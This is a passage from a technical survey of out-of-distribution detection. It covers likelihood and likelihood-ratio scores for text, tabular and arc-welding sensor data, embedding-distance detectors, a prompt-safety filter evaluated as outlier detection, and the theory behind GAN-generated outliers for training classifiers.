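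The case for the density itself is weaker. Measuring the distance to the nearest training features works slightly better than the density on CIFAR-10 and much better on ImageNet-200, where the diffusion density performs close to chance and even a single Gaussian beats it. Järve and colleagues suggest that their diffusion network was too small for 200 classes, which is plausible, but nobody has yet shown that a larger one would catch up. They also found signs of overfitting on CIFAR-100, where the likelihoods of the test images had drifted away from those of the training images.

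Their most robust score compares classes instead of using density. It takes the classifier's five most probable classes, measures how well the diffusion model predicts added noise when given each class, and checks whether one class fits clearly better than the others. The score reached 80.9% on the near outliers for ImageNet-200, still slightly below nearest neighbours.

None of these scores uses outliers in training. The extra information comes from class labels, because the ResNet learned its features by separating the ID classes, and that training did little to preserve pixel detail that didn't help. A density model on pixels needs no labels, so switching to a classifier's features loses that advantage.

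## Does likelihood work better on text, tables and sensor data?

Likelihood has a better but uneven record outside images. On tables of numbers, it rarely ranks anomalies as more likely than normal data. On text, its AUROC ranges from below 1% to nearly 100%, depending mostly on whether the detector compares the likelihood with a second model's.

Because texts vary in length, a threshold on their total probability mostly separates long texts from short ones. If the negative log-probability of ordinary prose averages 5 bits per token (a word or part of a word), a 200-token letter totals 1,000 bits, while ten tokens of gibberish at 15 bits each total only 150. Researchers therefore usually divide the total by the number of tokens or report perplexity, which gives the same ranking.

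Dividing by length doesn't remove the influence of common wording. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) used perplexity to measure how unfamiliar a statement is to a language model. For OLMo, a family of models with public training data, perplexity correlated strongly with how often a statement's word sequences occur in those data. The researchers also made statements less familiar without changing their meaning, by adding typos, using unusual word order and translating them into French or Spanish. A perplexity threshold would therefore tend to flag a well-known fact full of spelling mistakes and pass a new topic described in everyday words. Frequent words affect likelihood in much the same way as black pixels do in images of digits.

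Early language models did well at detecting unfamiliar text when real outliers were available for training. Hendrycks and colleagues trained small models on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of newspaper English, and used them to detect other kinds of text. AUROC was 81.2% for models that predicted words and 77.5% for models that predicted characters. Outlier Exposure, which adds real outliers to training, raised these figures to 99.2% and 86.3%. Character models may gain less because much of their likelihood comes from spelling, which all English text shares. These results are now mainly of historical interest, since current language models are much larger and train on much broader text.

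### Scoring the output instead of the input

A translation or summarisation model gives the probability of an output $y$ for a given input $x$, and says nothing about how probable the input is. The obvious outlier score is therefore the average surprise over the $T$ tokens of the model's own output:

$$S(x) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}, x).$$

*Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* (Ren, Luo and colleagues, 2022) compares perplexity to MSP, because both scores measure a model's confidence in its own answer. That confidence can be misplaced in text too. For example, the paper's summariser, trained on BBC articles, often summarised CNN articles as "All images are copyrighted". A stock phrase like that is probably easy to predict, so a useless summary can have low perplexity.

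They proposed using embeddings instead, the network's internal feature vectors averaged over all tokens. They fitted one Gaussian to the embeddings of the training data and another to those of general web text. They then took an input's Mahalanobis distance to the training Gaussian and subtracted its distance to the web-text Gaussian. This relative distance applies the likelihood-ratio idea to features. The table gives AUROC in per cent for the BBC summariser.

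| Score | CNN and Daily Mail | Other news publishers | Reddit stories | Chat dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity of the output | 42.4 | 66.5 | 90.9 | 85.1 |
| Mahalanobis, input | 65.1 | 79.9 | 97.4 | 99.5 |
| Relative distance, input | 82.8 | 93.0 | 99.8 | 99.9 |
| Relative distance, output | 95.8 | 96.2 | 99.8 | 99.8 |

Perplexity ranked the CNN and Daily Mail articles as slightly more normal than the BBC's own. On the news articles, the output embeddings worked better than the input embeddings, perhaps because bad summaries look very different from the reference summaries. For an English-to-French translation model, the input embeddings generally worked better. Perplexity scored between 34.3% and 65.7% on nine test sets, while the relative distance for inputs reached at least 79.8% on all but the legal text, where it scored 38.9%. The legal text shared more individual words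 with the training data than any other set did.

A later repetition makes the translation result less certain. In *AP-OOD*, Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026) also found that perplexity did badly on summaries, with a mean AUROC of 63.8% over four sets. But on translation it averaged 72.3%, slightly better than the Mahalanobis distance of the output embeddings (71.5%) and slightly worse than nearest neighbours (74.4%). On texts about computing, perplexity reached 91.3%, compared with 34.3% in Ren and colleagues' tests. Both groups trained a Transformer of the same standard size on the same corpus, but one trained for 2 million steps and the other for 100,000. It is unclear whether this explains such a large difference. Either way, a perplexity result for one translation model may not hold for another.

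Perplexity suits translation better than summarisation, and Hofmann and colleagues suggest this is because a source sentence has few good translations, while an article has many equally good summaries. High perplexity is therefore a sign of trouble in translation, but in summarisation it can occur even when the article is familiar.

### Dividing by the base model

The likelihood ratio needs a background model, and users of language models often have one already. They usually start with a general model, the base model, and fine-tune it, which means training it further on text from their own field. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, score a text by

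$$S(x) = \frac{p_{\text{base}}(x)}{p_{\text{tuned}}(x)},$$

where a high value indicates an outlier. The logarithm of this ratio is a sum over tokens, so common words largely cancel. Suppose the field is law. If both models give "the" a probability of 0.5 at some position, it adds nothing to the score. If the base model gives "plaintiff" a probability of 0.001 and the fine-tuned model gives it 0.02, that one word lowers $\log_2 S$ by 4.3 bits and marks the text as legal.

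In the likelihood ratio, the base model stands in for the unknown distribution of outliers, so outliers are modeled as ordinary human language about something else. For most uses, this is far more realistic than the uniform distribution implied by a plain likelihood threshold, under which text outliers would be gibberish.

The next table shows AUROC in per cent for models fine-tuned on 20 Newsgroups, a collection of posts from online discussion groups. The last column gives results for an older method that measures distances between the features of RoBERTa, a smaller language model.

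| Outliers | Llama 2 7B, likelihood | Llama 2 7B, ratio | Mistral 7B, likelihood | Mistral 7B, ratio | RoBERTa distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences (SST-2) | 0.8 | 100.0 | 0.8 | 99.5 | 100.0 |
| Short inference problems (RTE) | 6.3 | 100.0 | 7.4 | 99.7 | 100.0 |
| Full film reviews (IMDB) | 75.5 | 100.0 | 76.7 | 99.9 | 99.0 |

Length probably explains much of the failure of plain likelihood here. The formula uses the total probability of the text, so single sentences score as more normal than newsgroup posts, which are much longer. Full film reviews are also long, and likelihood detects them better than chance. Dividing by the base model's probability removes the problem because both probabilities have the same number of factors.

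These tests are too easy to show that the ratio beats other detectors. The RoBERTa distance is also nearly perfect, and four other older methods scored between 91.9% and 98.1%. Zhang and colleagues note that earlier researchers, using smaller models, found that the ratio did worse than contrastive learning, which trains features to keep different classes apart. They report that the ratio overtakes contrastive learning as models grow.

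Short questions are harder, since they contain few tokens over which a difference can build up. For these, Zhang and colleagues let the fine-tuned model answer and then compute the ratio for the question $q$, the answer $a$, the two together, or the answer given the question:

$$S_{a \mid q} = \frac{p_{\text{base}}(a \mid q)}{p_{\text{tuned}}(a \mid q)} = \frac{S_{q,a}}{S_q}.$$

This approach was tested on MetaMath, a version of Llama 2 fine-tuned on mathematics problems. Asked whether the United States has nuclear power plants, MetaMath calculated that 30 of the 50 states is 60%, then took 60% of 50 and answered 30. There is no particular reason for such an answer to be likely under either the base model or a model of sensible mathematics, so theory doesn't settle which likelihood ratio is best. In the experiments, using both the question and the answer consistently improved detection for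 some kinds of short question.

They also applied the ratio to spam detection. It worked reasonably well without any examples of spam, and it became competitive with the best spam filters once they fine-tuned the base model on spam. The fine-tuned version no longer relies on a guess about what outliers look like, because its base model was trained on examples of them.

### Perplexity against distances between embeddings

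Many text detectors measure distances between embeddings instead of using likelihood. Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2023) found in *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?* that a simple cosine distance, which compares the directions of two feature vectors, outperformed the other detectors they tried on large language models.

Distance methods usually average the embeddings of all tokens in a text before measuring distance, and averaging can hide an anomaly. In an example from Hofmann and colleagues, each normal text has one token embedding near $(1,1)$ and one near $(-1,-1)$, while each outlier has one near $(-1,1)$ and one near $(1,-1)$. Both kinds of text average to about $(0,0)$, so no distance between averages can separate them.

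Their method, AP-OOD, learns a weighted average. For a matrix $Z$ of token embeddings and a learned vector $w$, it computes

$$w^{\top} Z\, \mathrm{softmax}(\beta Z^{\top} w)$$

and measures how far this number lies from the corresponding value for the whole training set. With $w = (1,1)$ and $\beta = 1$, the normal token at $(1,1)$ receives 98% of the weight and the result is about 1.93. Both tokens of an outlier are perpendicular to $w$, so its result is 0. AP-OOD adds up the squared differences over many such vectors. With $\beta = 0$ all tokens get equal weight, and with as many vectors as the embedding has dimensions, the method becomes the ordinary Mahalanobis distance.

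Hofmann and colleagues compared AP-OOD with perplexity on Pythia-160M, a small language model that predicts text from left to right, as current large ones do. Its training data, the Pile, is a large mixture of web pages, books, code and other text. These are the AUROC figures in per cent:

| Score | 4chan posts | Annual reports | COVID articles | Clinical notes | Tweets | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
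| Perplexity | 65.1 | 48.3 | 89.5 | 85.9 | 99.2 | 77.6 |
| Mahalanobis | 35.3 | 54.7 | 75.5 | 75.7 | 97.9 | 67.8 |
| Nearest neighbours | 39.3 | 59.4 | 70.6 | 75.6 | 81.5 | 65.3 |
| AP-OOD | 88.0 | 68.1 | 91.8 | 86.4 | 99.1 | 86.7 |

Perplexity beat the two older distance methods on everything except company annual reports, where it was no better than guessing. These reports contain many standard phrases, which may make them easy to predict even for a model trained on few such reports.

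AP-OOD has the best mean AUROC, but its advantage over perplexity nearly disappears when the threshold is set to accept 95% of ID texts. At that threshold, AP-OOD missed 55.8% of outliers on average and perplexity missed 59.3%. On 4chan posts, AP-OOD missed more than perplexity (88.3% against 72.7%) despite its much higher AUROC.

It is also hard to say what counts as out-of-distribution for a large language model. Hofmann and colleagues point out that developers often keep the training data secret, the data are very broad, and training has several stages with different data. The likelihood ratio between a fine-tuned model and its base model avoids some of this difficulty, because the fine-tuning data define what is in-distribution.

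### Unsafe prompts as atypical inputs

Developers have used perplexity to filter suspicious prompts, but embeddings can serve the same purpose. In *Trust the Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) treat safety as OOD detection. Their system, T3, learns what harmless prompts look like from about 40,000 examples and flags anything that differs from them. It trains on no harmful examples, so in principle it doesn't depend on a list of known dangers.

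T3 compares embeddings of prompts and, despite its name, doesn't use the likelihood of the text. Each of three separate networks embeds every prompt. In each embedding space, T3 draws a ball around every safe example, reaching its $k$-th nearest safe neighbour, and records whether a new prompt falls inside any of these balls and how many. It then draws a ball around the new prompt, reaching its $k$-th nearest neighbour among the other prompts under test, and records whether any safe examples fall inside and how many. A Gaussian mixture or a one-class support vector machine converts the resulting 12 numbers into an outlier score, after being fitted to the numbers for safe prompts. Because half of the numbers depend on the other prompts under test, a prompt's score can change from one batch to another.

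On six collections of toxic or hateful text, the support-vector version reached an AUROC of 96.3% to 99.4%. With the threshold set to catch 95% of the harmful text, it wrongly flagged between 2.0% and 18.6% of safe prompts. Ganguly and colleagues describe the 2.0%, on OffensEval, as a 37-fold improvement on the best rival's 75.2%, but their own table shows a lower rate of 51.7% for Perspective API, a comment-moderation service. Perspective API slightly outperformed T3 on another of the six sets.

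The safe prompts in these tests came from the same collections of instructions as T3's training data, while OffensEval and several other harmful sets consist largely of tweets. T3 may therefore be recognising tweets as much as hatred, and these scores don't show how it would treat harmless tweets. T3 did much worse on some sets of harmful requests that look more like ordinary prompts. On two such sets, BeaverTails and XSTest, its two versions scored between 58.0% and 72.8%, while DuoGuard, a classifier trained to recognise harmful text, scored about 85% and 84%. On OR-Bench, which tests for needless refusals of delicate but harmless requests, T3 flagged 22% to 25% of safe prompts, against 15% for the safety classifier Llama Guard 3.

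T3 also depends on clean examples of safe text. Ganguly and colleagues trained it on the preferred answers in a human preference dataset, with the rejected answers as outliers. Every method they tested performed close to chance, because the preferred answers contained a lot of toxic language and were nearly identical to the rejected ones in embedding space.

### Tables of numbers

Kim, Phee and Yoon found that the likelihood paradox is rare in tables in *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (2026). They tested NICE, a simple normalising flow with the same volume term for every input, on all 47 tabular data sets in the ADBench benchmark. They trained it on half the normal rows and tested it on the other half plus all the anomalies. Thresholding its likelihood gave a mean AUROC of 85.8%, while the best of 13 other detectors reached 83.6%.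 They chose every detector's settings to maximise this average, so all the figures are somewhat optimistic.

The likelihood scored below 50% on only one data set, yeast, where it reached 46.5%. Eight of the 13 other detectors also scored below 50% there, so the data set seems to be hard for detectors in general. Kim and colleagues count a failure as paradoxical only if most other detectors do better and even the smallest of their leads is large. This rule is lenient, because a single detector with a tiny lead is enough to keep a failure from counting as paradoxical. But the result hardly depends on the rule, since no detector beat the flow by more than 16.6 percentage points on any of the 47 data sets.

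They attribute the difference from images partly to the number of dimensions. Most of these tables have fewer than 100 columns, while a small colour image has 3,072 values. When features are independent, their log-likelihoods add up, so a small bias in each can produce a total bias much larger than the standard deviation. Suppose anomalies score an average of 0.1 bits higher per feature than normal data, with a standard deviation of 1 bit per feature in both groups. With 10 features, the total difference is 1 bit, the standard deviation is 3.2 bits and AUROC is about 41%. AUROC falls below 0.01% with 3,072 features, because the difference grows to 307 bits and the standard deviation to only 55 bits.

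To test this, they reduced images to a smaller number of roughly independent components. With CIFAR-100 as the training data and SVHN as the outliers, AUROC rose from 8.4% with 1,024 components to 34.9% with 30. With the data sets swapped, it fell from 99.3% to 86.2%. Both results moved closer to chance (50%), which suggests that having fewer dimensions would protect tables from the worst failures but would not by itself make likelihood a good detector.

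Columns in a table also tend to be less closely related than neighbouring pixels. Kim and colleagues estimated the intrinsic dimension of each data set and divided it by the number of features. The ratio was at most 2% for four standard image sets, but between 39% and 81% for four of the tables. Of the 28 tables on which the flow did not rank first or second, 82% had a ratio below 50%. This supports their explanation only if low ratios were less common among the other 19 tables.

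None of this directly tests the autoregressive models used for text and images. The closest model tested was a masked autoregressive flow, which predicts each column from the earlier ones. It trained stably on only seven of the data sets, and the simpler NICE had a higher AUROC on five of those seven.

### Sensor readings from arc welding

Hahn, Voets and colleagues (2025) tested an autoregressive detector in a more practical setting, manufacturing. *Out of Distribution Detection for Efficient Continual Learning in Quality Prediction for Arc Welding* describes a model that predicts from electric current and voltage whether a weld is sound. A quantised autoencoder turns the measurements into tokens, and a transformer learns both to predict the next token and to classify the weld. The outlier score is the average negative log-likelihood per token, so detection needs no additional model.

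They trained the model on overlap joints, in which one metal sheet lies on top of another, and tested it on T-joints. Their measure combines detection with the accuracy of the quality predictions, so it isn't comparable with AUROC. On this measure, the likelihood scored 0.35, with a standard deviation of 0.08 over five training runs. A score based on the classifier's uncertainty estimate reached 0.34, MSP 0.30 and the autoencoder's reconstruction error 0.28. The likelihood's lead over the runner-up is much smaller than the variation between runs.

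Hahn and colleagues used the detector to decide when to retrain the model. Checking a weld means cutting it open, so every new label is expensive. They simulated 53 successive batches of welds with changing settings and joint types, and retrained only when the likelihood indicated a change. This happened 17 times, which saved 67.9% of the labels. Accuracy dropped temporarily around batches 10 to 15, but after batch 20 it was about as good as with retraining on every batch. A model that was never retrained kept getting worse. The simulation didn't include retraining 17 times at regular intervals, so it is unclear how much of the saving came from detecting changes rather than simply retraining less often.

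## How does a GAN learn to produce outliers near the edge of the data?

Likelihood detectors use a separate density model and leave the classifier unchanged. Lee and colleagues instead train the classifier itself on outliers from a GAN. Outlier Exposure later adopted their classifier loss, so for image classifiers the two methods differ mainly in where the outliers come from.

### The game between generator and discriminator

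Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced the GAN and compared it to a contest between counterfeiters and the police. The counterfeiters' part falls to the generator $G$, a network that turns a vector $z$ of random numbers into a sample $G(z)$, such as an image. The discriminator $D$ is a separate network that estimates the probability that an image is real. Both networks train on the same quantity:

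$$V(G, D) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{in}}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))].$$

$V$ is high when the discriminator $D$ gives real images a high probability and generated ones a low probability. Training alternates between adjusting $D$ to raise $V$ and adjusting the generator $G$ to lower it. In a discriminator step, the program draws a batch of real images and a batch of generated ones and adjusts $D$ slightly to better tell them apart. In a generator step, it computes how each pixel of a generated image affects the discriminator's output and uses this to adjust $G$ so that its samples look more real.

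Early in training, the generated images are so poor that $D$ rejects them with near certainty, and $\log(1-D)$ hardly changes when the samples improve a little. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore train the generator to raise $\log D(G(z))$ instead. This makes the training signal about a hundred times as strong at $D = 0.01$ and leaves the end point of the game unchanged.

For a fixed generator with density $p_G$, the best possible discriminator is

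$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{in}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x) + p_G(x)}.$$

Where real images are three times as common as generated ones, the optimal discriminator $D^*$ outputs 0.75. *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) describes this optimum as a local density ratio. The odds $D^*/(1-D^*)$ equal $p_{\text{in}}/p_G$, so the discriminator learns a likelihood ratio even though neither network computes a likelihood.

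With this discriminator, $V$ equals $-\log 4$ plus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two distributions. This divergence is the average of the Kullback–Leibler divergences of each distribution from their midpoint. The generator does best when the Jensen–Shannon divergence is zero, which means that its samples follow the training distribution exactly and the discriminator outputs 1/2 for all of them.

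A fully trained GAN is not much use as an outlier detector. Its generator produces samples but doesn't provide a likelihood that could be compared with a threshold. Its discriminator cannot tell real images from generated ones, and its output is theoretically undefined wherever neither kind occurs.

### A classifier that is unsure about outliers

Suppose for now that some outliers are available, with distribution $p_{\text{out}}$. Lee and colleagues train a classifier $P_\theta$ with what they call the confidence loss:

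$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim p_{\text{in}}}\big[-\log P_\theta(y \mid x)\big] + \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{out}}}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\mathcal{U} \,\|\, P_\theta(\cdot \mid x))\big].$$

The left-hand term is ordinary cross-entropy on labelled images. The right-hand term measures how far the predictions on outliers are from the uniform distribution $\mathcal{U}$, and $\beta$ sets its weight. For $K$ classes,

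$$\mathrm{KL}(\mathcal{U} \,\|\, P_\theta) = -\log K - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log P_\theta(k \mid x).$$

With ten classes and natural logarithms, the penalty is zero when the prediction is spread evenly. It is 0.45 for a prediction of 55% for one class and 5% for each of the others, and 1.85 for a prediction of 91% and 1%. The penalty grows without limit as the probability of any class approaches zero. With $P_\theta$ and $\mathcal{U}$ swapped, it could not exceed $\log 10$, or 2.30. Sricharan and Srivastava (2018), in *Building robust classifiers through generation of confident out of distribution examples*, keep Lee and colleagues' order for training the classifier because it pushes predictions more strongly towards uniformity.

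The remaining problem is choosing the outliers, since nobody can sample every kind. Lee and colleagues tested whether it helps to place them close to the data. They drew two classes of points from Gaussian distributions in the plane and trained a small network, with two hidden layers of 500 units, to separate them. They also gave the network 100 outliers, scattered over a square from −50 to 50 in each direction in one run and from −20 to 20 in another.

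With the wide square, the network was still overconfident in empty areas next to the labelled points. With the narrow square, it was confident only where there was labelled data, and undecided throughout the rest of the wide square, including the parts where it had never seen an outlier.

Much of the difference comes from how densely the outliers cover each square. The wide square has one outlier for every 100 square units, and only about 16 of its 100 outliers land in the central area. The narrow square has one for every 16 square units. Lee and colleagues expect that the wide square would work as well with enough extra outliers, but the number needed grows quickly with dimension. Going from the narrow square to the wide one multiplies the area by 6.25. In the 3,072 dimensions of a small colour image, the same change of width multiplies the volume by about $10^{1222}$.

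The experiment supports their hope that low confidence at the edge would spread outwards, but only in two dimensions and over a limited distance. Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, cite a proof that almost all networks built from piecewise-linear units, which include most standard networks, become arbitrarily confident far enough from their training data. Low confidence therefore can't spread indefinitely in these networks. Pixel values have a fixed range, so the theorem doesn't establish what happens on actual images, but it is a reason to test for low confidence beyond the edge rather than assume it.

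### Opposing terms in the generator's loss

To produce outliers near the edge, Lee and colleagues add the classifier's penalty to the ordinary GAN game:

$$\min_G \max_D \;\; \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_G}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\mathcal{U} \,\|\, P_\theta(\cdot \mid x))\big] + V(G, D).$$

The GAN term favours samples that the discriminator classifies as real, while the KL term favours samples for which the classifier assigns similar probabilities to all classes. The table shows how the two terms combine for a single sample when $\beta = 1$, using invented values for the discriminator's output and the KL penalty.

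| Generated sample | $D$ | $\log(1-D)$ | KL penalty | Generator's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical training image | 0.50 | −0.69 | 1.85 | 1.16 |
| Image at the edge of the data | 0.30 | −0.36 | 0.10 | −0.26 |
| Static, classifier undecided | 0.001 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Static, classifier confident | 0.001 | 0.00 | 1.85 | 1.85 |

The image at the edge has the lowest loss, as intended. The bottom row shows a weakness. A classifier that is wrongly confident about static needs to be trained on static, but the generator's loss is highest there, so the generator learns not to produce any. Sricharan and Srivastava object for this reason that the classifier learns only from samples close to the edge.

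Lee and colleagues justify the KL term by treating it as a substitute for density, with $p_{\text{in}}(x) \approx \exp(\mathrm{KL}(\mathcal{U} \,\|\, P_\theta))$. Under this approximation, lowering the KL penalty moves samples to where training data are sparse. But the approximation requires a classifier that is confident on the data and undecided elsewhere, which is what the method is supposed to produce. The approximation also fails for ambiguous training images. A digit halfway between a 4 and a 9 may leave the classifier undecided even though such digits are common in the data.

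The generator was also tested separately, with the classifier held fixed. On points in the plane drawn from a mixture of two Gaussians, an ordinary GAN covered the dense regions and the new one covered their boundary. On MNIST, the new GAN's samples looked less like digits than an ordinary GAN's, though some still looked like new digits. In both tests the fixed classifier had already trained on outliers, which were points from a surrounding box in the first test and Gaussian noise in the second. The results therefore show that a generator can find the edge when a suitable classifier already exists, but not that it can do so while the classifier is still learning.

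### Training the three networks together

In the full method, the classifier and the GAN train at the same time:

$$\min_G \max_D \min_\theta \;\; \mathbb{E}_{p_{\text{in}}}\big[-\log P_\theta(y \mid x)\big] + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{p_G}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\mathcal{U} \,\|\, P_\theta(\cdot \mid x))\big] + V(G, D).$$

Each round of training consists of three updates:

1. The program draws real and generated images and adjusts the discriminator to raise $V$.
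2. It draws new random vectors and adjusts the generator to lower $\log(1 - D(G(z)))$ plus $\beta$ times the KL penalty.
3. It draws labelled images and generated ones and adjusts the classifier to lower the confidence loss.

The generator lowers the KL penalty by moving its samples to where the classifier's predictions are already close to uniform, and the classifier lowers it by making its predictions on those samples more uniform. After training, only the classifier is needed, and its maximum softmax probability is the detection score.

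This algorithm does not steadily decrease the objective, so Lee and colleagues are wrong to argue that it is guaranteed to converge for that reason. The discriminator's update is meant to increase the objective, so the total can rise and fall indefinitely. The other updates use small random batches, so they do not lower the full objective at every step.

Goodfellow and colleagues proved that the ordinary GAN converges under idealised conditions. The discriminator has to reach its optimum after every generator step, and each update has to change the density $p_G$ directly, rather than the weights of the network that produces it. *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) gives a similar condition, that the generator and discriminator can both be updated directly as functions. Lee and colleagues' algorithm takes one gradient step at a time on network weights, so neither result covers it.

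A tiny example shows what can go wrong. Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, consider real data that consist only of the number 0. The generator produces a single number $g$, and the discriminator's raw score for an input $x$ is $d \cdot x$, where a higher score means "fake". The solution is $g = d = 0$. With infinitely small training steps, the two parameters change at the rates

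$$\dot g = -d\,f'(dg), \qquad \dot d = g\,f'(dg),$$

where $f(t) = -\log(1+e^{-t})$. The quantity $g^2 + d^2$ then never changes, because its rate of change is $2g\dot g + 2d\dot d = 0$. The parameters circle the solution at a constant distance. When $g$ reaches 0, the discriminator's slope $d$ is at its largest, and it pushes $g$ out again on the other side. With finite steps taken at the same time for both networks, the circle widens. With alternating steps, as in Lee and colleagues' algorithm, Mescheder and colleagues observed stable cycles and no sign of convergence.

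This is a counterexample to the general guarantee, because the joint objective includes the ordinary GAN as the case $\beta = 0$. Lee and colleagues tried that value in their search for the best setting. A positive $\beta$ might help or hurt, but nobody seems to have proved either.

Adding a penalty on the discriminator's slope fixes the example. Mescheder and colleagues prove that training then converges if it starts close enough to the solution. That condition matters in practice. In *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* (2025), Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues trained GANs on a data set with 1,000 equally common kinds of image. Training still diverged when they penalised the slope on real images alone, which is enough for the proof. Penalising it on generated images as well made training stable, but with the classic GAN loss the generator produced only 693 of the 1,000 kinds. With a loss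 that scores each generated image relative to a real one, it produced all 1,000.

Lee and colleagues' algorithm has no slope penalty, and they trained each model for a fixed 100 passes through the data. Even if training does not converge, the classifier may still learn from the images the generator produces along the way. But the outliers can change from one stage of training to the next, and if the generator omits some kinds of image, the classifier probably gets no outliers near them.

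### What the classifier's confidence measures

The classifier's best response to a given generator has a simple formula. Let $q_k$ be the probability that the classifier assigns to class $k$ at a point $x$. Apart from a constant, this point contributes to the confidence loss

$$-\,p_{\text{in}}(x) \sum_k p(k \mid x) \log q_k \;-\; \beta\,p_G(x) \sum_k \frac{1}{K} \log q_k \;=\; -\sum_k w_k \log q_k,$$

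with weights $w_k = p_{\text{in}}(x)\,p(k \mid x) + \beta\,p_G(x)/K$. Since the probabilities must add up to one, the sum is smallest when each $q_k$ is proportional to its weight. The weights add up to $p_{\text{in}}(x) + \beta\,p_G(x)$, so

$$q_y = \frac{p_{\text{in}}(x)\,p(y \mid x) + \beta\,p_G(x)/K}{p_{\text{in}}(x) + \beta\,p_G(x)}.$$

Take ten classes, $\beta = 1$ and an image whose correct class has a true probability $p(y \mid x)$ of 0.98:

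| $p_G / p_{\text{in}}$ | Calculation | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.98 / 1 | 0.98 |
| 1/4 | (0.98 + 0.025) / 1.25 | 0.80 |
| 1 | (0.98 + 0.1) / 2 | 0.54 |
| 4 | (0.98 + 0.4) / 5 | 0.28 |

As generated samples around $x$ become more common relative to real ones, confidence falls towards 0.10, the value for an even spread. Confidence depends on this ratio, not on the absolute amount of training data around $x$. It therefore stays high for a rare kind of training image if the generator seldom produces anything similar, and falls for a common kind if the generator produces it often.

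Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, prove the same result for training outliers from any source. They write it with the probability $r(x) = p_{\text{in}}(x)/(p_{\text{in}}(x) + \beta\,p_G(x))$ that an input is ID, in a mixture with $\beta$ outliers for every ID input:

$$q_y = r(x)\,p(y \mid x) + \frac{1 - r(x)}{K}.$$

When the densities are equal, this gives $0.5 \times 0.98 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.54$, as in the table. Meinke and Hein had earlier based a classifier on the same mixture.

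For images that are equally easy to classify, ranking by confidence therefore gives the same order as ranking by $p_{\text{in}}/p_G$. This is the likelihood ratio of the Neyman–Pearson lemma, with the generator's distribution in place of the unknown distribution of outliers. It would be the best possible ranking if real outliers resembled the generated ones.

When some images are harder to classify than others, confidence reflects both the density ratio and that difficulty. A genuine training image with $p(y \mid x) = 0.5$ has a confidence of 0.50 even if the generator never produces anything like it, which is lower than the 0.54 of a clear image in a region where half the samples are fake. Bitterwolf and colleagues give the extreme example of a classifier that identifies which country issued a one-euro coin. All the coins share one side, so the correct prediction for a photograph of that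 side is an even spread across countries. If poker chips serve as training outliers, the confidence loss trains the classifier to predict an even spread for them too, so confidence cannot distinguish a poker chip from the shared side of a coin.

An extra class for outliers would solve the coin problem, because the network could assign poker chips to it. But Bitterwolf and colleagues found that an outlier class performed only about as well as the confidence loss. They trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with outliers from OpenImages, a collection of nearly nine million varied photographs, and set the threshold to accept 95% of ID images. An ordinary classifier missed an average of 53.0% of outliers over seven test sets. Training with the confidence loss reduced this to 15.2%, and adding an outlier class, with images scored by the highest probability among the ordinary classes, reduced it to 16.5%.

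Lee and colleagues had found a much larger difference when the only training outliers were house numbers. A CIFAR-10 classifier trained with an outlier class had an AUROC of 5.6% against LSUN, a collection of indoor and outdoor scenes, compared with 34.8% when trained with the confidence loss. They attribute this to overfitting to the house numbers. Both results are worse than guessing, so for unfamiliar scenes the choice of outliers seems to have been a bigger problem than the choice of loss.

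### The trouble with a perfect copy

The formula implies that a generator can match the training distribution too closely. If the match were exact, $p_G/p_{\text{in}}$ would be 1 everywhere and the confidence on every clear image would fall from 0.98 to 0.54. The ranking of the images by confidence would not change, because each confidence would be the same increasing function of $p(y \mid x)$. This would not help detect outliers, since the generator would never produce any.

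The joint objective doesn't rule out a generator that copies the training data. Suppose that the generator does this and that every ID image is equally easy to classify, with a probability of 0.98 for the correct class and the remaining 0.02 spread evenly over the others. For $\beta = 1$, the classifier's best response gives 0.54 to the correct class and 0.051 to each other class. Every generated image then incurs the same KL penalty of 0.44, so the generator can't reduce its loss by favouring some training images over others. It could avoid the penalty by moving samples to an empty region where the classifier is undecided, but the best discriminator would classify those samples as generated with certainty. That would raise $\log(1-D)$ from −0.69 to 0, an increase larger than the 0.44 reduction in the penalty. No network can improve by changing alone, so an exact copy is an equilibrium of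 the game.

Real images differ in how hard they are to classify, so the generator would favour ambiguous training images, on which the classifier is already uncertain. These aren't outliers either. Any practical benefit of the method probably depends on the networks not reaching this equilibrium.

The formula also applies only to a classifier with unlimited capacity and data, and only at points where real or generated samples occur. Bitterwolf and colleagues warn that a network may approach the optimum extremely slowly, and they recommend training outliers that could fall anywhere in the input space, so that the ratio is defined everywhere. Samples generated at the edge of the data cover only the region near it. For an image well beyond the edge, both densities may be practically zero, and the classifier's confidence then depends on how the network extrapolates.

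### An earlier generator guided by PixelCNN++

Half a year before Lee and colleagues, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2017) showed in *Good Semi-supervised Learning That Requires a Bad GAN* that a generator that copies the data distribution perfectly is useless for a related task, semi-supervised learning, in which only a few training images have labels. A common method gives the classifier an extra class for generated images, so that it can also learn from unlabelled images what real images look like.

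There is a proof that if the generator matches the data exactly, any solution that fits the labelled images alone can also solve the full problem. The best prediction is then a probability of 1/2 that each image is fake. A sufficiently flexible network can output this probability whatever it predicts about the real classes, so the generated images don't constrain those predictions.

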